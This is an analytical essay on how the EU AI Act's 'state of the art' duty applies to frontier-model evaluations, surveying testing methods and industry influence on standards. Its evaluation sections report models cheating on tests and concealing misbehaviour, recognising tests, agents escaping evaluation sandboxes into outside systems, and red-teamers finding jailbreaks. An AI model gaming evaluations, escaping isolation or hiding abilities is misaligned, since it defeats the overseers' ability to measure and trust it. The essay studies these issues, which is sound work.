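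In the Code's copyright chapter, "state of the art" does not seem to mean widely adopted. According to the law firm Freshfields, the protocols for reserving copyright that providers must respect include those that are "state-of-the-art", including "technically implementable", and "widely adopted" by rightsholders. Together, these criteria are close to the lowest tier, but the drafters would not have needed to add "widely adopted" if a state-of-the-art protocol were widely adopted by definition.

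Cost complicates the comparison with the middle tier, because that tier allows cost to be considered and Article 55 does not mention it. Cost can still matter through proportionality, a general principle of EU law. Article 56(2)(d) also calls for codes of practice to contain measures proportionate to the severity and likelihood of the risks. A provider could therefore argue that the cost of a second study with hundreds of volunteers would be far out of proportion to the little it could add, but not that it is short of money.

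The most serious objection concerns the phrase "assured practical suitability". Suppose one protocol gets a model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another gets the same model to solve 60%. If the scoring is sound, the second protocol is better at bringing out the model's ability, and anyone can confirm this by repeating both. But nobody knows whether a third protocol would reach 90%. Unlike an engineer, who can measure the dust that gets past a filter, an evaluator cannot measure the ability that a test has missed. The middle tier therefore provides a way to rank evaluation methods, but not to establish that the best of them is good enough. Even with this limit, a provider that used the first protocol when the second was available would be in breach.

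### The case for the state of science and technology

German drafters reserve the highest tier for very great hazards, and the AI Act covers some hazards of that kind. A systemic risk, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act's recitals mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over a model. Under the Kalkar court's rule, the more serious a possible harm is, the lower its probability must be. The same reasoning would require the most thorough tests for the models that could do the most damage.

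The Code adds two arguments. Its recitals recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot be assessed completely because scientific data is lacking, and its glossary names research first when it describes the forefront. A practical argument is that criminals can read research papers too. If a paper describes a way to get far more out of a model, they can try it soon afterwards, whether or not anyone has turned it into a standard protocol.

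EU judges have required this level before without explicit wording in the law. The Habitats Directive requires an "appropriate assessment", a weaker term than "state of the art", before an authority approves a project that is likely to harm a protected natural site. In 2004, in a case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea (C-127/02), the European Court of Justice held that the assessment must use the best scientific knowledge in the field, and that the authority may approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains.

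However, the Habitats Directive allows approval only once the authority has ascertained that the project will not harm the site, and the Act has no such condition. A provider does not need a licence to release a model, and the Commission can step in afterwards by restricting the model or having it withdrawn. The third tier gets its force from withholding a licence until somebody can build the precaution, and that rule can't apply to Article 55(1)(a) because there is no licence to withhold. The article's wording also counts against placing the duty in the third tier, because a provider can't use a protocol that does not exist.

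EU law also has another phrase for the latest science. The 1985 Product Liability Directive refers to "the state of scientific and technical knowledge", which the EU's Court of Justice took to include the most advanced level of that knowledge. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, keeps nearly the same phrase and was adopted in October 2024, a few months after the AI Act. Legislators could have used similar wording in the AI Act if they had wanted model evaluations to meet that level.

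The argument from severity fits Article 55(1)(b) better. That point requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and it doesn't mention the state of the art. Suppose researchers found good evidence that a model can hide a dangerous ability during tests, and that no existing protocol detects this. A provider that ran the best protocols would have met its duty under point (a), but it would still have an unresolved risk under point (b) and might have to delay the release or restrict what the model can do. Similarly, under emissions law, a permit must go beyond best available techniques if the air around the plant is still too dirty.

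### Published readings

The most developed proposal is a memo of 29 April 2026 by The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It covers the Code's use of "state of the art" and offers three criteria, which the two organisations say follow EU legal precedent.

- Availability means that a provider could technically adopt the measure. The inventors need not publish everything if secrecy protects the method, and partial disclosure may be enough.
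- Proportionality means that the measure offers the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, precaution justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost.
- Verifiability means that independent people can check the claims made for the measure, through transparent documentation and, where it involves tests, reproducible results.

The memo also gives a reason for looking beyond the providers. If the state of the art goes beyond best practice, and best practice is what providers accept, then something other than their acceptance must decide. The authors give that role to the wider community of experts, and accept peer review, independent reproduction and structured expert judgement as ways of validating a claim. (They also propose a procedure for the AI Office.)

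The memo does not use the German tiers, but its criteria match the middle tier on all four tests. Specialists' judgment, rather than providers' habits, determines what qualifies. A measure must work and be feasible, and its cost is weighed against its benefit. The match is weakest on proof in use, because peer review shows only that other researchers found a paper sound. A peer-reviewed method that nobody else has run would not have "assured practical suitability". The verifiability criterion mostly solves this problem if the AI Office insists that somebody has actually reproduced the method, not just that somebody could.

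Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, starts from the British safety-law principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must take a precaution unless the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. He writes mainly about high-risk systems and ties the state of the art to what competent peers would do now, which excludes outdated and purely theoretical methods. As techniques improve, a provider may leave less risk in place. If nobody yet knows how to solve a problem, the provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now.

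That last point rules out the third tier, under which the lack of a solution counts against the applicant. The reference to competent peers is closer to the lowest tier, although Teichmann elsewhere speaks of measuring solutions against the cutting edge. The memo's criteria and a comparison with peers could lead to different results. Suppose five of six providers give a model ten attempts at each hacking task, and a university publishes a reproducible protocol with a hundred attempts that any of them could afford. Under the memo's criteria the providers should switch, but under a peer comparison the five could say that they do what competent companies do. The memo's criteria seem to fit Article 55 better, since the article omits the words "generally acknowledged", which would have supported the peer comparison.

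Others doubt that the text supports any particular tier. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning", and so leaves providers to define it while experts still disagree about the methods. This fairly describes the providers' position today, but it does not follow that every definition is equally good. German courts gave the phrase "generally recognised rules of technology" a settled meaning without a statutory definition.

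### The middle tier, with reservations

| Test | What Article 55 and its context indicate | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acceptance counts? | No "generally acknowledged"; the Code looks beyond what providers accept | State of technology |
| How much proof in use? | A protocol that others can run, with no requirement of wide use | State of technology; the lowest tier if "standardised" means long settled |
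| Does cost count? | Not mentioned, but it enters through proportionality | State of technology |
| What if the measure cannot be achieved? | Point (a) covers existing protocols and tools; point (b) may still require action | State of technology for testing |

The evaluation duty most resembles the middle tier, the state of technology. The highest tier is unlikely, because the wording and the lack of a licence both count against it. The choice between the lower two is much closer. The omission of two words is weak evidence for the middle tier, because ISO treats both phrases as equivalent, and the Code's glossary, which points most clearly to that tier, does not bind a court. The duty's purpose favours the middle tier, because the lowest would let a handful of companies set their own standard for testing the most dangerous models. A rough estimate is that a court is twice as likely to choose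 the middle tier as the lowest.

A harmonised standard on model evaluation could change this in practice without a court ruling. If it used the Commission's definition of accepted good practice, providers that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity, and the level applied in practice would drop towards the tier of recognised rules. A ruling on "state of the art" in the GDPR or NIS2 would also matter, since the court might apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. A revised Code that no longer placed the state of the art beyond best practice would matter too.

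An accident could have the opposite effect. If a model caused serious harm after passing the best available tests, the Commission might rely more on Article 55(1)(b), and legislators might consider requiring a licence. If all providers adopted the best protocols as soon as they appeared, and used them long enough to trust them, the lower two tiers would require the same tests, and the choice between them would mainly affect the burden of proof.

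## How mature are today's methods for testing frontier models?

If the evaluation duty belongs to the middle tier, a provider has to use the most advanced methods whose practical suitability is assured. Testers now use six main kinds of method on frontier models, and the practical suitability of some is much less assured than that of others. TeleTrusT assesses security products by how far experts recognise them and how well they have proved themselves in use. These two criteria also suit tests of AI models, although no expert panel seems to have applied them to evaluation methods yet.

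*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and finds a "significant shortage" of evaluations that are both widely adopted and good enough, even though tests have improved over the last few years. It also points out that a test measures what a model can do, whereas risk depends on who uses the model and what protections are in place. Testers have little guidance on how to estimate risk from a test score.

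### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, each with a stored answer or an automatic check. The tester gives the model every problem, software marks the replies, and the score is the share that are correct. Any team that has the problems can repeat the test, and nearly every developer publishes benchmark scores when it releases a model. A low score on a dangerous subject can also help rule out a risk, as when a model fails basic questions about bacteria.

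Benchmarks become less useful over time, and SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Engineers chose the bugs from 1,699 candidates, with three people checking each one. A model succeeds if its fix passes tests that the model cannot see.

The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

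In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify. One set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one problem described a single mathematical bug, but its tests also covered two related bugs. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

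About 16% of the problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that score, but some had solved flawed problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors thought almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, evidently because it had seen them in training.

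OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a human researcher then reviewed these more closely and judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, engineers judged 249 tasks broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty.

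The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The leading model must have passed some of the broken tasks, since no model could have passed more than about 70% if they had all been impossible. It could do so partly because some tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The engineers named such weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

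Tests that are too strict therefore make a model look weaker than it is, while leaked answers and lenient tests make it look stronger. Underestimating a model is the worse error when a provider wants to show that it is harmless. Benchmarks are still good for comparing models cheaply and for showing that a model lacks some basic knowledge, but each one eventually stops being useful, and its developers may not notice when it does.

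### Long autonomous task suites

A model may answer hundreds of questions well and still fail at a job that takes a day. Task suites test the ability to do longer work by giving an agent a computer, tools and a task to finish alone. The best-known suite comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. They summarise a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

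To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results:

share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs to complete a task, h is the horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In an invented example, a model solves 94% of ten-minute tasks, 70% of two-hour tasks and 30% of eighteen-hour tasks. The fitted curve has k of about 0.77 and crosses 50% at six hours, which is the model's horizon.

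Developers use the method when they ask METR to test a model before release. Forecasters rely on it too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer.

The curve assumes that a task gets steadily harder for a model as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version predicts results better, and he recommends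 publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon.

The suite also has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged version in which 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called this version nearly saturated. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five tasks are designed to take sixteen hours or more. With so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

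An even bigger problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

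| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the test.

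The successor suite came out in November. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on tasks that software can check kept improving.

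Company data offer a rough check on what the horizons mean outside the laboratory. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%. A model with a horizon of eleven hours should complete well over half of the tasks in both groups. Success rates also ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models.

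Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the METR chart badly overstates what AI can do. He has a point about selection, since a test suite graded by software will favour clear-cut tasks. But "wrong" goes too far, because OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and its researchers give their agents messier work than METR does. A suite that overstates everyday usefulness may even be better for safety testing, because an attacker can choose the tasks a model does best.

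### Simulated attack ranges

A cyber range is a network of computers that testers build so that it can be attacked without harming anyone. The model, acting as an agent, has to break in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a goal. Unlike separate hacking puzzles, a range tests whether the model can link many steps without losing track, and testers can record how far it gets on each attempt.

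The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In a March 2026 study, it compared seven models released over eighteen months. With the same amount of computing, the oldest completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest 9.8. Using ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. The score therefore depends partly on how much computing the tester uses, and nobody can tell the most a model can achieve.

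In April, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. In May, a newer version finished in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the April result and from about 26% to 88% for the May result. The results prove that a model can complete such an attack, but they are not enough on their own to prove that the newer version was better.

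The range had no defenders to detect and stop an intruder, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. In the Code of Practice's terms, the test has good internal validity but unproven external validity.

Ranges must also be securely isolated, and in 2026 several were not. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A provider cannot call a test practically suitable if running it puts third parties at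 risk, so a protocol for ranges would have to cover isolation as well as scoring.

### Human uplift studies

Criminals will mostly use a model as an assistant, so some testers measure the person and the model together. If testers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, any clear difference between the two groups comes from the model. Doctors have used randomized trials to test drugs for decades.

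The most important trial of this kind for biological risk, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

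These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With only nine successes in total, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

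By the time the results appeared, developers had released several newer models. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with a model from 2026. Such a trial takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months to prepare and analyse, far longer than the 20 business days in the Code's example, so a provider that has to finish its assessment before release can hardly run one.

Controlled trials are still hard to replace, because people misjudge how much a model helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks and could use AI only on a randomly selected portion of them. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR was running a longer replication, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

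Few companies seriously study how much their models help people. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often pay too little attention to this, even in areas such as cyber-attacks. They attribute this partly to cost, since realistic studies need many qualified participants, and in fields that bear on national security the study itself may be dangerous.

### Red-teaming of safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful questions and answers. Red-teamers try to get past these defences. They most want to find a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that works for almost any forbidden question. The usual measures are how many attacks succeed and how many hours of skilled work the attacks take.

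Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters against questions about weapons, are a good example of such work. In a first round, which Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then revised the filters to block fewer harmless requests and opened the system to the public for about a week. One of the 339 participants in this second round found a universal jailbreak.

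A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove only that the testers did not find one in the time they had. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the effort needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A provider can usefully compare these hours with how long the criminals in its risk scenario would keep trying. However, the number depends heavily on who attacks, and testers have not agreed on how skilled a standard attacker should be.

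A statistical approach would give firmer numbers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a finding that leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after small changes of wording. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate and that software use random variations to estimate whether a system stays below it. They have tried the method on an automatic braking system, but they say it does not cover deliberate attacks, so it cannot replace red-teaming. If one wording in ten thousand gets past a filter, a random sample of a thousand will miss it about nine times out of ten, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

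Studies reviewed by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access, for example to its inner workings. Developers hesitate to give such access because they fear that the model or trade secrets will be stolen.

### Tests of a model's tendencies

The tests described so far measure what a model, or a person using it, is able to do. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give an agent a goal and an opportunity to reach it by deceiving its user, then check the record to see whether it deceived the user. They also search logs of ordinary use inside the company for incidents.

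In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published a study of training models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 sets of test situations, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. The researchers also found that models misbehave less when they recognise that someone is testing them, and that the training had made such recognition more common. They therefore could not tell how much of the improvement reflected a change in everyday behaviour.

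Models can recognise many tests, and increasingly do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder, partly for this reason and partly because models exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Test recognition affects every method here, because a model that behaves differently when tested may also hide what it can do. It affects tests of tendencies most, because their results are worth little if the model behaves differently outside the test.

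METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a good test result can be hard to interpret. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because safeguards that catch crude misbehaviour would probably also catch systematic attempts to gain power. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A good result could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that no traditional pre-release test can distinguish these cases, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

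Researchers take these tests seriously, and the Code requires them. But specialists have not agreed on which situations to use, how often to repeat the tests, or how to allow for a model recognizing that it is being tested. The method is like a promising device that works in the laboratory but has not yet been proven in an industrial plant.

### Attempts at common protocols

Article 55 asks for "standardised protocols and tools". Several groups are trying to supply them, and government institutes have made the most practical progress. In 2024 the UK institute published Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which other institutes, companies and researchers now use to build tests. Institutes from several countries and the AI Office have also run the same tests on the same models in joint exercises. In the third exercise, published in July 2025, they tested agents and focused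 on comparing their methods, because the same test can give different results when different teams run it. In January 2026 the American standards institute NIST issued draft guidance on running automated benchmarks. These efforts cover tools and general testing practice better than they cover any particular danger.

The formal standards bodies are further behind. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing international standards on AI risk management mainly address systems built for one purpose, because committees largely wrote them before general-purpose models appeared. More general standards call for independent review of a risk analysis but give little guidance on how to keep the reviewers independent. No harmonised European standard covers how to evaluate a frontier model, so providers cannot yet gain the Act's presumption of conformity for this duty.

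Reporting templates set out what a developer should disclose about its testing, without prescribing the tests. STREAM, to which METR staff contributed, lists the information readers need to judge an evaluation's rigour, and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. METR also worked on AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Both are voluntary. A template could reveal that a test used ten attempts when a hundred would have been better, but companies that follow the same template may still run different tests.

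METR's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why AEF-1 is needed. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

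In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly describe standards for cooperation between developers and outside assessors as "nascent", and say that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They propose four levels of assurance and think that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it in any important way, but the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

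### Placing the methods

In the table, "research stage" is TeleTrusT's zone for science and research, which corresponds to the highest tier. A method's tier applies when a competent team runs it well. A particular benchmark or range can rank much lower, as SWE-bench Verified now does. Confidence is low where a single new study could change a method's tier.

| Method | Tier | Reason | Confidence |
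|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | Generally recognised rules of technology, for comparing models and ruling out basic abilities | Nearly every developer uses them, and their faults are well documented; they cannot show that a strong model is safe | Medium |
| Long autonomous task suites | State of technology for tasks of up to about a working day; research stage beyond that | Leading evaluators rely on them, but the longest tasks are few and cheating can decide the result | Medium |
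| Simulated attack ranges | State of technology, if the isolation holds | A government institute has run the same range on models from several developers; no live defenders so far | Medium |
| Human uplift studies | State of technology | Experts trust randomised trials, but few exist for frontier risks and results arrive after newer models | Low |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | State of technology | It regularly finds real weaknesses; nobody has agreed how much effort is enough | Medium |
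| Tests of a model's tendencies | Research stage | Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and specialists disagree on how to correct for that | High |

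## Can the state of the art bind the companies that produce it?

Several methods in the last table come from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and decided when to abandon it, and Anthropic organised the attacks on its own filters. If the AI Office relies on such work to decide what Article 55 requires, the companies help write a rule they must follow.

### How the circle closes

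Article 55 requires the provider to use a protocol that reflects the state of the art, but no official text names the protocol for testing whether a model can break into computers, for example. The AI Office therefore has to look at what competent testers do. Many of those testers work for the developers, because an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers and thorough tests need a lot of computing power. Each developer decides how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and how much extra training to give the model, knowing that the Office will compare it with its competitors. The Office then finds whatever practice the developers share, so a company can meet the standard by matching its competitors, even though it helped to set that standard.

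The Code of Practice tries to prevent this by placing the state of the art above best practice, meaning what providers accept. But the Code's measures were close to what companies already promised. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the draft measures for frontier models with documents from Amazon and other developers, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. It does not claim that those companies comply with the law, and a policy document does not prove that a company runs the tests it describes. The overlap could also mean that the drafters simply asked for things companies can do.

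California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on the industry more openly. Under a passage quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), large developers must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The formal standards contain little about testing frontier models, so for now most of the content comes from industry consensus.

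Outsiders can also contribute to this circularity. METR wrote an example framework that developers may copy freely, but says it does not believe the framework is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. If most developers copied it anyway, it would become common practice.

### Sinking, rising and stalling

Suppose six developers each give their models a hundred attempts at every hacking task. One is late for a launch and cuts the number to thirty, and nothing bad happens. Two others follow because they don't want to lose three weeks to a competitor, and soon thirty is normal. If the law measures companies against common practice, the standard has fallen from a hundred attempts to thirty without any company breaking it.

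The standard can also rise. If one developer publishes a protocol that reveals model abilities the others have missed, and the law holds companies to the best proven method, the other five have to match it. The leader may welcome this because it has already paid for the method and its rivals now have to pay too. But a leader could also promote a protocol that only a company with its computing budget can run, which would keep smaller competitors out of the market without making anyone much safer. This is one reason to consider cost when setting the standard.

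A standard stops improving when nobody gains by showing that a better method exists. For example, a developer's staff might discover privately that two days of extra training on similar tasks doubles their model's evaluation score. If they publish, the AI Office can expect the extra training from every provider, including their employer, whose model will be the first to look more dangerous. If they don't publish, the standard stays the same. This can happen without any conspiracy, and outsiders see only a method that every provider seems to accept.

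### The car makers who agreed not to clean better

Competitors have agreed to hold a technology at the legal minimum. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides with a catalyst, much as power stations do, but the catalyst needs a urea solution called AdBlue. The car carries this in a separate tank that has to be refilled. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the tank then empties sooner or has to be larger.

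According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish edition of the official summary of its decision in case AT.40178, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 kilometres. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres, so for most makers the tank would hold 8 to 10 litres.

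Small tanks saved weight and space, but the size of the tank and the distance between refills together limit how much AdBlue a car can use. For example, if better cleaning took 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres (an invented figure), a ten-litre tank would be empty after about 6,700 kilometres. The manufacturers knew that using more AdBlue could clean exhaust beyond the legal requirements in some real driving conditions, and they signalled to one another that they would not aim for that. They also exchanged figures on tanks, ranges and consumption. The infringement ended on 1 October 2014, when they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank. Euronews (2021) reports that the deal removed the threat that one manufacturer would clean better than the others.

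The Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler had reported the cartel in December 2015 and paid nothing, although its fine would otherwise have been about €727 million, according to *Uncharted legal territory?*, an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog. To calculate the fines, the Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of the cars concerned, multiplied it by 5.27 years, and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent. It then deducted 20% from the total, which was almost exactly one year's sales, because it had never before fined a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

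The case is good evidence that competitors will agree to stall, but weaker evidence that their agreement made cars pollute more. Such an agreement is illegal even if nobody carries it out, so the Commission did not have to show that it affected air quality. The actual tanks remained much larger than those the companies had discussed. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* stresses this and adds that most of the group's vehicles had two tanks.

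The car makers could not change the legal minimum, because EU law set the emission limits in numbers. Article 55 sets no numerical minimum, so if frontier developers agreed that none of them would test its models more rigorously than the rest, they would limit their own efforts and, under a standard based on common practice, what the law requires of them.

Agreeing to keep quiet can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car makers and their lobby group €458 million. Youboox's *EU fines carmakers €458 million for anti-recycling cartel* (2025) reports that they had agreed not to compete on advertising how recyclable their cars were and to stay silent about recycled materials. AI developers who agreed not to publish comparisons of their safety tests would take a similar risk.

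Competition law also leaves room for useful cooperation. In a letter to the car makers (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), the European Commission's competition department listed joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies had written common quality requirements for parts, which was acceptable because these were minimums and each company could demand more. They had also developed a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, but each manufacturer adapted it to its own cars. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably build common testing software and agree on a minimum protocol, provided that none of them promised not to do more.

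Competition law fines deter only agreements and coordinated conduct. They do not apply if each developer decides independently that publishing a better test is not worth the trouble.

### A committee in which every group has a veto

Germany's nuclear standards committee, the Kerntechnischer Ausschuss or KTA, deals with the same problem by allocating seats. According to *Recommendations and other regulations*, a page of the government's nuclear safety portal, five groups have seven seats each:

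- nuclear authorities of the states and the federal government
- manufacturers and developers of nuclear installations
- operators
- authorised experts and advisory organisations
- other authorities and organisations in the field

A standard needs the votes of five-sixths of the 35 members, which means at least 30. Manufacturers and operators together have 14 votes, so they cannot pass a standard that suits only them. But any group can block a standard by voting unanimously against it, because the remaining 28 votes are not enough.

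The committee's standards do not bind anyone by themselves. However, according to BMUV's *Safety Standards of KTA*, an operator that follows them has generally taken the precautions that the state of science and technology requires. Much of the everyday content of the highest German tier therefore comes from a committee that writes standards where its professions already agree, although the Kalkar court had tied that tier to the latest scientific findings. A researcher with new evidence about cracks in steel has to persuade at least 30 members, some of whom build or run reactors, before the committee changes its text.

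In a well-designed committee such as the KTA, the authorities can veto any change that would weaken a standard. The same rule lets manufacturers or operators block changes that would make it stricter. Wolf's complaint about industry influence on nuclear standards can therefore be right even though the industry has no majority.

A stalled committee is tolerable under German law because parliament and the licensing authorities can still require more than the KTA does. An authority must also consider a tenable dissenting finding, and a court can annul the licence if it does not. The AI Act has no licence for a court to annul. The taskforce for the Code's signatories also lacks the KTA's balance, because its members are the companies, although the AI Office chairs it.

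### What the choice of tier changes

If Article 55 requires only what most practitioners accept, the few companies that build frontier models set their own standard, because they are the practitioners. They would not have to use an outsider's better test until most of them had adopted it.

The lowest tier works better in building law because thousands of builders compete for customers who can hear the neighbours through a poorly insulated wall. That competition pushed practice ahead of the written sound-insulation standard. Customers of an AI service cannot tell whether its model was poorly tested for biological weapons risks, so there is little reason to expect the same pressure on AI companies.

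The middle tier avoids the problem of companies setting their own standard, because under it a proven method counts no matter who developed it. A provider can't rely on its competitors' practices, just as the manufacturer in the airbag case couldn't rely on industry custom. On this reading, the state of the art can bind the companies that produce most of it, as long as people outside those companies can find better methods and prove that they work.

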